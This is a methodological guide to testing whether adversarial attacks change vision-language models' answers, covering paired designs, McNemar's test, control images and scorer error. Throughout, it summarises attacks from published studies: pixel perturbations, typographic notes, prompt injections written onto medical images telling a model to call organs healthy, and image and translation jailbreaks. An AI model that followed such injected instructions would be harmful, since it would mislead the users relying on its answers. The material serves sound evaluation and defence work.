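# Testing whether an adversarial attack changes a vision-language model's answers: paired designs, significance tests and corrections for many comparisons

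## Clean images, attacked images and the four possible outcomes

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, a user can give it a scanned invoice and ask for the total. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) describes the usual design. A visual encoder turns the image into vectors of numbers, a projection module converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model writes an answer from the converted image and the question.

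An adversarial attack on a VLM alters the image to change the model's answer, while the user's question stays the same. In *AVERT*, a paper on defending VLMs, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker controls only the image, which may come from a website or a message, and cannot change the user's question or the model's parameters.

The oldest kind of attack changes pixels. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, describe a budget that caps how far the pixel values may move, which attackers usually set low enough that a person notices nothing. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the name "adversarial examples" for the resulting images, in which people still recognise the original subject but the model goes wrong. Zini and colleagues made a VLM describe a picture of a military tank as an ambulance. Typographic attacks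 instead put misleading words into the scene. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed objects beside a handwritten note with an unrelated word, such as "taxi" next to a clock. In visual prompt injection, the picture contains an instruction that the model may follow in place of the user's request. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, wrote an instruction to call the organ healthy onto cancer images. Some of their text was faint or tiny, but *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a test of how well VLMs follow instructions, reports that plainly visible handwritten or printed tasks also distract them. The kinds overlap, and Nguyen and colleagues use "visual prompt injection" for pixel changes that force the model to output an attacker's text.

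Evaluators measure an attack's effect by comparing a model's answers on clean images with its answers on attacked versions of the same images. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) did this with 100 surgical video clips in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. The accuracy of one model, GPT-o4-mini-high, fell from 65% to 24% when misleading text stayed on screen for the whole clip. A fall that large hardly needs a significance test, but a fall of a few points does, and the first step in testing is to decide what to count.

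### From a free-text answer to a yes or a no

A VLM answers in sentences, but the tests for comparing two rates need each answer reduced to a yes or no. The evaluator therefore chooses which event to count, called the target outcome, and a rule for recognising it. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the one the attacker chose. Success rates for the two can differ greatly. At the smallest pixel budget that Zini and colleagues tried, targeted attacks on Phi-3.5-Vision succeeded 2.0% of the time and untargeted attacks 93.0%.

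The simplest rule is to make the model choose from a set of options. Westerhoff and colleagues asked each model what the image showed, offered "(a) clock" and "(b) taxi", and told it to reply with only the letter. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), a benchmark of ordinary image damage such as blur and noise, also used multiple-choice questions, with an answer extractor that maps whatever the model wrote to one of the options.

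Open-ended answers need more careful scoring. When the attack aims to force one fixed string, Nguyen and colleagues count a success if the answer begins with that string. For longer target texts, they find the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the answer and the target, ignoring case and punctuation, and count a success if that sequence covers at least 80% of the target. When the attacker wants a tool call (a command to other software, such as one that deletes e-mails), the output must contain the attacker's exact arguments.

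When no string rule fits, a judge scores the response. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as anything that maps a response to 0 or 1, whether a person, a simple text match or another language model. Zini and colleagues used a small language model to judge whether two descriptions referred to the same thing.

Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on the target outcome. Suppose a model answers "watch" for a clean image of a clock and "taxi" for the attacked version. The attack succeeded if the target outcome is the answer "taxi", but not if it is any wrong answer, because the model was already wrong on the clean image.

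Some rules score the two runs together. For attacks that append spam to an otherwise helpful answer, Nguyen and colleagues count a success only if the spam appears for the attacked image and not for the clean one. This avoids attributing to the attack any spam the model would have written anyway, but it discards the opposite case, in which the spam appears only for the clean image. A paired comparison needs both cases, so it requires a separate verdict on each run.

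### The paired table

A pair is two runs of the same question, one with the clean image and one with the attacked version. Each run either shows the target outcome or does not, so every pair falls into one of four groups. The target outcome appears in both runs for *a* pairs, only in the attacked run for *b* pairs, only in the clean run for *c* pairs, and in neither run for *d* pairs.

Take an invented evaluation of 200 images with one question each, where the target outcome is, say, a wrong answer:

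| | Attacked run: target outcome | Attacked run: no target outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean run: target outcome** | *a* = 12 | *c* = 8 | 20 |
| **Clean run: no target outcome** | *b* = 24 | *d* = 156 | 180 |
| **Total** | 36 | 164 | *N* = 200 |

Four quantities follow from the counts:

- clean rate = (*a* + *c*)/*N* = 20/200 = 10%
- attacked rate = (*a* + *b*)/*N* = 36/200 = 18%
- net change = (*a* + *b*)/*N* − (*a* + *c*)/*N* = (*b* − *c*)/*N* = 16/200 = 8 percentage points
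- flip rate = (*b* + *c*)/*N* = 32/200 = 16%

The count *a* cancels out of the net change, and *d* affects it only through the total. The 156 images that the model gets right both times and the 12 that it gets wrong both times therefore give no information about the direction of the attack's effect, which depends only on the 32 discordant pairs, where the model is right in one run and wrong in the other.

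Although an attack isn't designed to correct wrong answers, *c* is not zero because a model that is unsure about an image can switch from wrong to right, as well as from right to wrong, when the image changes. Saxena and colleagues call right-to-wrong changes harmful flips and wrong-to-right changes helpful flips, and found both for nearly every kind of image damage they tried. When they horizontally mirrored the images in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of professional-level questions, an average of 7.2% of answers across nine models went from right to wrong and 3.6% from wrong to right.

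Some images are harder than others, so two separate sets of 200 might differ in difficulty even before any attack. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, notes that pairing, which here means using the same images in both runs, removes this source of variation and generally makes a real difference easier to detect.

*b* and *c* are easy to swap when comparing papers, so it helps to check how each paper labels the cells. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, number the cells by row and column, so with the clean run in the rows, their *n*₁₂ is *c* and *n*₂₁ is *b*. Williams writes 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, so with the clean run first and a wrong answer as the target outcome, *n*₁₀ is *b* and *n*₀₁ is *c*.

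The phrase "attack success rate" needs the same caution. Chouldechova and colleagues describe it as the fraction of attacks that a judge rated successful, and observe that its exact meaning differs across studies and even within them. The invented evaluation can yield at least four versions:

| What the evaluator reports | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Target outcome on attacked images | (*a* + *b*)/*N* | 18% |
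| Target outcome on the attacked image and not on the clean one | *b*/*N* | 12% |
| The same, leaving out images that already showed it when clean | *b*/(*b* + *d*) | 13.3% |
| Attacked rate minus clean rate | (*b* − *c*)/*N* | 8% |

Nguyen and colleagues' rule for appended spam gives the 12% figure. GPT-4o missed 22% of lesions without an attack and 89% with one, and Clusmann and colleagues reported the difference, 67%, as the attack success rate.

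### Equal rates from unequal tables

The clean and attacked rates do not determine the four counts. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, work out the limits on these counts for image classifiers, models that assign each picture a label from a fixed list, and the same arithmetic applies here. If the target outcome appears in 20 of 200 clean runs and 36 of 200 attacked runs, the overlap *a* can be anywhere from 0 to 20. Lowering *a* by one raises *b* and *c* by one each, which leaves the net change the same but adds two discordant pairs.

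At one extreme, with *a* = 20, there are 16 discordant pairs:

| | Attacked: yes | Attacked: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean: yes** | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| **Clean: no** | 16 | 164 | 180 |
| **Total** | 36 | 164 | 200 |

At the other, with *a* = 0, there are 56:

| | Attacked: yes | Attacked: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean: yes** | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **Clean: no** | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| **Total** | 36 | 164 | 200 |

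Both tables show a rate of 10% on clean images and 18% on attacked images, a net change of 8 points, but the model behaves very differently in each. In the table with 16 discordant pairs, every change favours the attacker. In the table with 56, the model changes its verdict on more than a quarter of the images, with 36 changes favouring the attacker and 20 going the other way. The 16 to 0 split is much harder to explain by chance than the 36 to 20 split.

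Real evaluations show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Saxena and colleagues report that swapping colour channels caused a net accuracy loss of 3.3 points on MMBench, a benchmark of visual perception, and that left-to-right mirroring caused a net loss of 3.6 points on MMMU-Pro. The colour swap produced harmful flips on 4.5% of questions and helpful ones on 1.2%, a flip rate of 5.7%. The flip rate for mirroring was 10.8%. (Their own "flip rate" counts only changes from right to wrong.) These are ordinary distortions, not adversarial attacks, but the outcomes are counted in the same way.

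A reader who has only the two accuracy rates can estimate the number of discordant pairs more closely when the clean rate is high. Westerhoff and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy was 99.48% on clean images and 96.82% on attacked ones, or 6 and 37 wrong answers on 1,162 images. Between 0 and 6 images could have been answered wrongly both times, so there were between 31 and 43 discordant pairs. This range is narrow because GPT-4o made so few errors on clean images. In the invented evaluation, with 20 clean errors in 200, the range is 16 to 56, and the evaluator has to publish the four counts for anyone else to repeat a paired test.

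### Whether 8 points could be chance

No test is needed to compare the results on these 200 images, because 36 is more than 20. But evaluators rarely care about those particular images. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish a descriptive statement about the attacks that someone ran from an inferential claim about the wider population that those attacks represent. The observed rates only estimate the rates in that population, and another 200 images from the same source would have given somewhat different counts. The question is therefore whether an attack that makes no difference to the underlying rate could have produced an 8-point gap by chance.

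The null hypothesis of the significance test is that the target outcome is equally common on clean and attacked images in the population. This means that a discordant pair is equally likely to fall in *b* or *c*. Many individual answers can still change under this hypothesis, as long as the changes balance.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from what the null hypothesis predicts as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions were true. In the invented evaluation, it is the probability that an attack with no effect on the rate would produce a split at least as lopsided as 24 against 8. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list the common misreadings. A p-value of 0.03 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true, or that there is a 3% chance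 that luck alone produced the result, because the calculation assumes that luck alone was at work. A small p-value also does not show which assumption failed. The null hypothesis may be false, or the evaluator may have tried many attacks and reported only the one with the smallest p-value.

A p-value is significant if it is at or below the significance level, which is usually 0.05 and which the evaluator should fix before seeing the data. A false positive is a significant result when the null hypothesis is true, which here means crediting an attack with an effect it does not have. The power of a test is the probability of a significant result when the attack really changes the rate by a stated amount. For a given attack, power rises with the number of images.

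A test run at the 5% level should give false positives in about 5% of the cases where the null hypothesis holds, but for many tests the true rate is higher or lower. A conservative test has a true false-positive rate below its stated level, say 2% when the evaluator believes it is 5%, and an anti-conservative test has one above it. Conservative tests protect against false alarms, but Fagerland and colleagues point out that they also give needlessly large p-values and have poor power. In security work, low power can be a more serious problem than false alarms, since a team that relies on a conservative test is more likely to dismiss an attack that works.

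## Choosing the control images and scoring the answers

A significance test can make chance an unlikely explanation for a difference, but it cannot exclude other explanations. In the invented evaluation, wrong answers rose from 10% on clean images to 18% on attacked ones. That 8-point rise might come from the attacker's text or pixel pattern, from extra file compression that only the attacked images went through, or from a scorer that makes more mistakes on answers about attacked images. Well-chosen control images help exclude other differences between the pictures, and checks on the scorer help exclude scoring errors.

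### What each control can show

A control is an image that the evaluator compares with the attacked one. The clean image is the usual choice, and the difference from it includes everything the attacker did. That is the right comparison for someone who only wants to know how much damage an attack does. It does not show which part of the change did the damage. A note reading "taxi" beside a clock adds a misleading word, but it also adds a bright rectangle and may hide part of the scene. Other controls keep some of these side effects and remove the rest:

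| Control | What it shares with the attacked image | What the remaining difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | The original scene | The effect of everything the attacker changed |
| Random noise of the same size | The amount of pixel disturbance | The effect of the attacker's particular pattern |
| Harmless text in the same place | The covered area and the presence of text | The effect of what the text says |
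| Matched twin | Everything except the attacking content | The effect of that content |

Random noise of the same strength is the natural control for pixel attacks, since ordinary image damage also changes answers. Suppose the model in the invented evaluation answered wrongly on 10% of clean images, 15% of images with random noise and 18% of attacked images. Noise of that strength would then raise the error rate by 5 percentage points, and the attacker's pattern would add only 3 more.

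The noise has to match the attack's typical change per pixel as well as its maximum. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026), a study of pixel attacks on four small VLMs, capped the change to each pixel at 16 of 255 brightness levels. Its reported signal-to-noise ratio of 25.2 decibels implies a root-mean-square change of about 14 levels. Noise spread evenly between −16 and +16 has a root-mean-square change of only about 9, so it would be too weak a control. Randomly flipping the sign of each change in the attack keeps the root-mean-square change the same. However, resizing smooths away such fine-grained noise more than a coarse pattern, so the evaluator should compare the strength of the noise and the attack at the image size the model receives.

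For text attacks, the matching control is harmless text of the same size and style in the same place. For example, a note reading "lamp", which is not an answer option, would cover as much of the scene as the "taxi" note without suggesting the wrong option. If both notes increase errors equally, the meaning of "taxi" did not cause the increase.

A stricter control is a matched twin, which differs from the attack image only in the content that makes it an attack. Lee and Choi (2026) built 6,168 such pairs in *Beyond the Verdict* to test VLMs as guardrails, models that screen web pages for an AI agent. The guardrail receives the user's instruction and a screenshot, and must decide whether any text on the page is meant to divert the agent from the instruction. In each pair, one image contained a command that conflicted with the instruction, and its twin contained a command that agreed with it,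 on the same page and in the same position and style. A language model wrote both commands in a single call so that they would be similar in length and punctuation.

A guardrail that compares the command with the instruction should flag the attack and clear its harmless twin. Of the attacks each model correctly flagged, the worst of six models cleared the twin in only 23% of cases and the best in 80%. In the remaining cases, the model also flagged the harmless command, so it may have flagged the attack because of how the text looked. A clean screenshot would not have exposed this, because it has no added text to flag. Some of the failures may be labelling errors, since models generated the commands and humans checked only a limited number of the labels.

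### What has to stay the same

Whichever control the evaluator uses, both runs must have the same question, model, model settings, image processing and scorer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a paired design that follows this principle. It covers text only, but the same logic applies to images. The team selected 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories, and sent them to eight models in plain form and again after rewriting them with jailbreak techniques, which try to get a model to produce something it would normally refuse. Every request opened a fresh conversation, both versions ran under the same generation settings, and the same automated evaluator applied the same safety standard to both responses.

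Their main measure, the "resilience gap", is the share of safe responses to plain requests minus the share of safe responses to rewritten ones. This equals the net change when the target outcome is an unsafe response. Across all models, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap varied widely between models. It averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it.

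The plain request is too coarse a control to explain those negative gaps. Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may have failed to understand the rewritten request, refused because it detected the jailbreak's style, or answered in a disguised form that the evaluator could not decode. Their results do not distinguish these possibilities. Testing harmless requests in the same jailbreak wrapping, the textual counterpart of the matched twin, would help, because a model that also refuses those requests is reacting to the wrapping.

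They also tuned the attacks on about 15 development requests that they left out of the final test. An evaluator who uses the test images to pick the strongest version of an attack will overstate its effect, because that version looked strongest partly by luck.

An attacked image that software has resized, padded and recompressed differs from the original photograph in more than the attack. The evaluator can avoid this by sending the clean image through the same steps with the attack switched off. Such details can matter. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) compared two renderings of one kind of attack image, which differed in their padding and borders. On Gemma-3-4B, the version with white padding succeeded on 60% of requests and the other on 41%. They ran each request only once in this comparison and treat the gap as descriptive, but it is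 larger than many effects that evaluators set out to measure.

### Tracing an effect to one property of the image

Chen and colleagues studied jailbreaks in which the image helps convey the harmful request, using 313 requests and five main models. These attacks have no original photograph to use as the clean image, so the baselines were the request as plain text alone and the request with an unrelated harmless image. GPT-4o complied with 1.3% of the requests as text alone, none with the harmless image, and 28.4% with one type of attack image.

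The attack image therefore mattered, but these baselines do not show why. Earlier papers had offered competing explanations, including that a cluttered picture with many tiles distracts the model from safety and that the picture supplies a context that fits the request. Published attacks differ in clutter, context and several other ways, so comparing their success rates cannot show which explanation is correct.

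Before running any model, Chen and colleagues measured several properties of each image: the number of tiles, the amount of fine detail, the compressed file size, whether the tiles were photographs or AI-generated scenes, and how similar the content was to the request. They attributed a difference in success to one property only if no other measured property had changed. Otherwise they called the difference "jointly attributed" and did not divide it among the properties.

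The rule disqualified most of their comparisons. One attack puts parts of the request in three tiles of a twelve-tile grid and distractors in the other nine. On Qwen3-VL-8B, replacing unrelated photographs in the distractor tiles with generated scenes that fitted the request raised success by 9.3 points. The new tiles also differed from the old ones in origin, detail and file size, so the increase is not clear evidence for the context explanation.

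To isolate the effect of relevance, the team reassigned the generated scenes to the wrong requests. Both conditions used the same scenes, so average detail and file size hardly changed and only the match between scene and request differed. Success on Qwen3-VL-8B fell by 11.9 points. Five of the study's contrasts remained significant after correction for the number of tests, but this was the only one the team could attribute to a single measured property.

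However, none of the other four main models showed a significant effect. It is also unclear whether a fitting scene makes the model more compliant or a harmful scene on the wrong topic makes it more cautious. Chen and colleagues note that a control set of harmless generated scenes would help, but they did not run it.

Applying the rule also revealed a mistake in their earlier comparisons. To test the clutter explanation, they had built images with one, four and twelve tiles, and success on Gemma-3-4B rose by 46 points from one tile to twelve. But the text of the harmful request was missing from the images with the fewest tiles and visible in those with the most. The rise could have occurred because the model could now see the request, so it is no evidence about clutter.

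A corrected test always used twelve tiles, kept the three request tiles in view and varied only the number of different distractor pictures. Success on Gemma-3-4B was 46.0% with one picture, 46.0% with three and 45.4% with nine. On Qwen3-VL-8B it rose from 18.5% to 22.0%, which was not significant. The number of tiles stayed fixed, so whether tile count matters is still unknown. An evaluator can catch such mistakes early by checking that the attacking content is legible in every condition that is supposed to contain it.

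### How the target outcome decides the result

With the images settled, the result still depends on what counts as success. Liu and Lao aimed to make VLMs output one of seven phrases, such as "visit www.example.com", in reply to ordinary questions about a picture. They collected 6,615 pairs of clean and attacked answers and scored them in several ways:

| What counts as success | Share of pairs |
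|---|---|
| The wording differs clearly from the clean answer (text similarity below 0.85) | 66.4% |
| A language-model judge finds a substantial or complete change | 46.6% |
| The attacked answer has any trace of the attacker's content | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| It has the phrase or a close relative, such as "account number" for "card number" | 0.287% (19 pairs) |
| It has the phrase itself, or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

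The attack very often disrupts answers but almost never plants the attacker's message. Someone who reports only "attack success" could accurately give either rate, and readers would draw opposite conclusions about the danger depending on which one they saw.

The 66.4% also needs care because it averages very different results. Three of the models gave clearly different wording on 98.6% to 100% of pairs, while the fourth, BLIP-2, which accounts for a third of all pairs, never did. Liu and Lao attribute the zero to features of BLIP-2's architecture and of their attack method, and suggest that the model's design may offer a defence. But according to their appendix, BLIP-2 merely repeated the question for both clean and attacked images. An attack on the image cannot disrupt answers that do not depend on the image, so the zero is poor evidence of robustness. A simple check is to swap in a completely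 different clean image and see whether the answer changes.

For the other three models, the study compares attacked images only with clean ones, so it is unknown how much of the disruption random noise would also have caused. The models ran without random sampling, so variation between repeated runs probably doesn't explain the disruption, but any small change to the pixels can alter the wording of a long answer.

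Neither measure fits the paired table without modification. Text similarity shows that two answers differ but not in which direction, so it cannot separate *b* from *c*. Like the rule for appended spam in *AVERT*, the rule for planted content can give *b* but never *c*.

A loose definition of success can reverse the sign of an effect. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three text-only models. A keyword rule that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language-model judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was gave 2.7%. For one model, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed only translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps an attacker.

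They also ran the requests unchanged. Across the three models combined, these plain requests succeeded 12.7% of the time under the keyword rule and 8.0% under the judge. With translation, the success rate was 83.3 points higher under the keyword rule but 5.3 points lower under the judge. The comparison also favours the attack because each translated request had four attempts and each plain request had only one, whereas a fair control would have as many attempts as the attack.

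### Five response states

Right and wrong are sometimes too few categories. Wei and colleagues split the pairs from image classifiers into five states by also asking whether a wrong answer stayed the same:

| State | Clean answer | Attacked answer | Cell if the target outcome is any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness | right | right | *d* |
| Harmful flip | right | wrong | *b* |
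| Correction | wrong | right | *c* |
| Persistent error | wrong | the same wrong answer | *a* |
| Changed error | wrong | a different wrong answer | *a* |

The label-change rate is the share of images whose answer changes at all. It includes changed errors as well as harmful flips and corrections, so it can exceed the flip rate. If 5 of the 12 pairs in cell *a* of the invented evaluation are changed errors, the flip rate is still 16%, but the label-change rate is 37/200, or 18.5%.

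Changed errors matter most for targeted attacks. When the target outcome is "taxi", the earlier change from "watch" to "taxi" moves from cell *a* to cell *b*. A harmful flip from "clock" to "watch" moves from *b* to *d*, because "taxi" appears in neither run. An evaluator can redo the count later only if they stored the answers themselves, not just whether each was right.

Published summaries are enough to rebuild the table when each question has only two options, because there is only one wrong answer and changed errors cannot occur. The label-change rate is then (*b* + *c*)/*N* and the accuracy loss is (*b* − *c*)/*N*, so half their sum is *b*/*N* and half their difference is *c*/*N*. For example, a label-change rate of 16% and a loss of 8 points give 12% and 4%, or 24 and 8 pairs out of 200. With three or more options, changed errors add an unknown, so the reader can only set limits on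 *b* and *c*.

For free-text answers, the evaluator also needs a rule for when two wrong answers count as the same, such as "car" and "automobile". The five states also do not include confidence. Wei and colleagues point out that a prediction can stay correct while its confidence falls below the level at which a system accepts it, a loss to the user that accuracy does not measure.

### How scoring errors change the measured effect

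In the counts so far, we have assumed that the scorer is always right. Let *p* be the true rate of the target outcome. The scorer's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real target outcomes that it marks as target outcomes, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of other answers that it marks as target outcomes by mistake. These false positives are single answers, not whole comparisons as in a significance test.

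A fraction *p* of the answers shows the target outcome, and the scorer marks a share TPR of them. The remaining fraction, 1 − *p*, does not show it, and the scorer marks a share FPR of those. Adding the two gives the rate that the evaluator sees on average:

observed rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

Chouldechova and colleagues use the same formula to show that two equally vulnerable systems can appear to differ. Here it is for the invented evaluation:

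| Condition | True rate | TPR | FPR | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 13.5% |
| Attacked, with a real effect and the same scoring errors | 18% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 20.3% |
| Attacked, with no effect and more false positives | 10% | 0.90 | 0.13 | 20.7% |

When the scorer has the same error rates in both conditions, the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). The 8-point difference becomes 8 × 0.85 = 6.8 points. Equal error rates therefore shrink a real effect but do not, on average, create one when the true difference is zero.

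Unequal scoring errors can produce a measured effect even when the attack has none. In the last row, the attack leaves the true rate at 10%, but the scorer wrongly marks 13% of the other 90% of attacked answers, instead of 5%. The false effect is 0.90 × (0.13 − 0.05), or 7.2 points, which is larger than the effect measured for the real attack. Adding images makes the 7.2 points look more certain without correcting the error, because the test treats the scorer's verdicts as correct.

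A scorer that errs at the same rate on both runs also distorts the paired table. If its errors on the two runs of a pair are independent, the true split of 24 against 8 becomes an expected split of about 29 against 15. Most of the extra discordant pairs come from the 156 images that the model got right both times, because the scorer mistakenly marks one of the two answers as incorrect. The smaller gap between the counts and the larger total both make the effect harder to distinguish from chance.

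### Evidence that scorers err differently across conditions

Answers produced under attack are often stranger than clean ones, which makes them harder to score. Chouldechova and colleagues collected examples of scoring errors from earlier studies. One judge marked answers as harmful when they contained only the model's token for an unknown word or the end of a text. Several common judges produced false positives on hallucinated answers, which some attacks may cause more often than others. Two judges often marked one model's distinctive safe answers as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

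Overall accuracy can hide such problems. Chouldechova and colleagues constructed an example in which two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%. On the first system, the judge misses 24% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, it misses 10% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes. An evaluator should therefore report TPR and FPR separately for each condition.

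Some attacks try many inputs and keep the ones that a scorer rates highest. Using the same scorer for the final count can add to the imbalance, because the attack has already selected for that scorer's false positives. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues disclose as a limitation that the model they used as the final judge had also guided the search in one attack.

Even careful scorers find jailbreak responses hard to judge. Maple and colleagues found that their evaluator passed 16.4% of the jailbreak responses that humans labelled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those labelled safe. Chen and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, and that using a judge from another company changed the success rates by up to 18 points. They treat differences of about 10 points as close to the limit of what their scoring can support, and their main finding, a difference of 11.9 points,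 is only slightly larger.

### Blind scoring, human audits and correction

The easiest precaution is to hide from the scorer which answers came from attacked images. The evaluator removes file names and labels, mixes the two sets and has each answer scored separately. Liu and Lao varied the order in which their judge saw the clean and attacked answers, but they labelled each one, so the labels always identified the attacked answer. Even without labels, a garbled answer can reveal that its image was attacked. Blinding also doesn't correct a scorer that misreads garbled text for reasons unrelated to the label.

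A human audit measures the scorer's remaining errors. People label a random sample of answers from each condition without seeing the scorer's verdicts, and the evaluator then calculates TPR and FPR separately for clean and attacked answers. Rarer outcomes need larger samples. Liu and Lao checked their judge on 110 pairs, found no false positives for planted content, and concluded that their rates were, if anything, too low. However, the labels they describe as human came from another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. Even if those labels were perfect, finding zero errors in a sample of that size is compatible with a true FPR of nearly 3%, about four times the 0.756% of pairs in which the judge found any planted content.

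With error rates in hand, the evaluator can solve the formula for the true rate:

*p* = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the case with no real effect, the clean rate becomes (0.135 − 0.05)/0.85 = 10% and the attacked rate (0.207 − 0.13)/0.77 = 10%, so the false effect vanishes. This correction works only if the error rates were measured on the same kind of answers as the observed rate. In the MLCommons figures, the TPR was higher than the FPR of 37.9%, so the observed rate should be at least 37.9% even if every response were safe. The benchmark's observed rates were 11.08% and 18.65%, so the formula gives negative values for both. The error rates from the human-labelled sample evidently do not apply to the full set of benchmark responses. Plain refusals, for instance, are easier to score than the partial or disguised answers that jailbreaks produce.

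Correcting the rates also adds uncertainty from the audit. If people label 100 attacked answers that lack the target outcome and the scorer wrongly marked 5 of them as having it, the true FPR could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. An observed attacked rate of 20.3% could then correct to anywhere from about 12% to 21%, a range wider than the 8-point effect. If the audit gives good reason to believe that both conditions share one FPR, most of this uncertainty cancels, and the corrected difference stays between about 7.7 and 8.6 points.

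The formula corrects rates, but a paired test needs the counts *b* and *c*. If time for human labelling is limited, an evaluator can have people relabel only the discordant pairs, mixed with some others so that the labellers cannot guess why they are seeing them. In the invented evaluation with equal scoring errors, that means relabelling about 44 pairs instead of 200. If the human labels are right, the expected split changes from 29 against 15 to about 21 against 7, close to the true 24 against 8. Relabelling does not recover the few truly discordant pairs that the scorer recorded as unchanged, and if the scorer misses more of them in one direction than in the other, a small bias remains.

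## McNemar's test and its versions

In the invented evaluation, 24 images showed the target outcome only when attacked and 8 only when clean. If the controls and the scorer are sound, we still need to test whether chance could have produced such an uneven split. The usual test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, where the same items go through two conditions, comes from McNemar (1947), *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions*. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to check whether a language model answers worse after compression. The original model corresponds to the clean run and the compressed model to the attacked run.

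### Each discordant pair as a coin toss

If the attack has no net effect, each discordant pair behaves like the toss of a fair coin, with heads for *b* and tails for *c*. The result of the invented evaluation is then like getting 24 heads in 32 tosses.

A fair coin gives 16 heads in 32 tosses on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from that average, is half the square root of the number of tosses, or 2.83. The observed 24 is 8 above the average, and 8/2.83 is also 2.83, so the result lies 2.83 standard deviations from what the null hypothesis predicts. The same calculation for any *b* and *c* simplifies to

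*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*)

The square of *z* is McNemar's statistic, (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*), which here is 16²/32 = 8.0.

The calculation treats the total of 32 discordant pairs as fixed. Another 200 images would have given a different total, but the total doesn't indicate which direction the changes favour. The coin model also assumes that the tosses are independent, which they would not be if the test included several questions about the same image.

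The two extreme tables from the first section have identical rates but give different test results. The split of 16 to 0 gives a statistic of 16 and a p-value of 0.00006, while 36 to 20 gives 4.6 and a p-value of 0.03. Sometimes the published rates are enough to determine significance without the full table. GPT-4o's error counts on the SCAM photographs allow at most 43 discordant pairs, and even with 43 the p-value is about 0.000002.

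### What the unchanged pairs contribute

The counts *a* and *d* do not appear in the formula because pairs with the same outcome in both runs give no evidence about which direction of change is more common. They still affect the size of the net change, because they count toward the total number of images. If the same 24 and 8 discordant pairs had come from 20,000 images instead of 200, the p-value would be the same, but the net change would be 0.08 percentage points instead of 8.

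Kübler and colleagues express the link through the share of discordant pairs that went the wrong way, *b*/(*b* + *c*). The rate rises under attack only if this share exceeds one half, and

net change = flip rate × (2 × share − 1)

In the invented evaluation, the share is 24/32, or 75%, and the formula gives 16% × 0.5 = 8 points. Williams lists the effect size Cohen's *g*, which is this share minus one half. By convention, values above 0.25 are large, so the example is on the border. But *g* would also be 0.25 if the same counts came from 20,000 images. Because it is a poor guide to how much damage an attack does, an evaluator should report the net change beside it.

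A small effect can also have a tiny p-value. Kübler and colleagues found that one form of compression lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1 8B by 0.79 points across several benchmarks, with a p-value of 0.00002. This effect is a tenth the size of the one in the invented evaluation, but the evidence for it is stronger.

Unchanged pairs take computing time but give no evidence about direction, so Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions that are unlikely to flip. They could remove almost half of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult knowledge questions, and keep most of the questions that flipped. An evaluator of attacks could save computing time in the same way, but the net change would no longer describe the full set of questions. In the invented evaluation, dropping all 168 unchanged pairs would raise the net change from 16/200, or 8 points, to 16/32, or 50 points. The evaluator also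 has to choose which questions to drop before anyone sees the attacked answers.

### From the split to a p-value

Several versions of the test turn the split into a p-value, and they give different answers for the same counts:

| Version | Calculation for 24 against 8 | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 16²/32 = 8.0 | 0.0047 |
| Continuity-corrected | (16 − 1)²/32 = 7.03 | 0.0080 |
| Exact binomial | 2 × P(8 or fewer tails in 32 tosses) | 0.0070 |
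| Mid-p | exact p-value − P(exactly 8 tails in 32 tosses) | 0.0046 |

The chi-squared, or asymptotic, version replaces the coin-toss probabilities with a bell curve. If the null hypothesis is true and there are many discordant pairs, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the distribution of a squared value from the standard bell curve. A value of 8.0 or more then has a probability of 0.0047.

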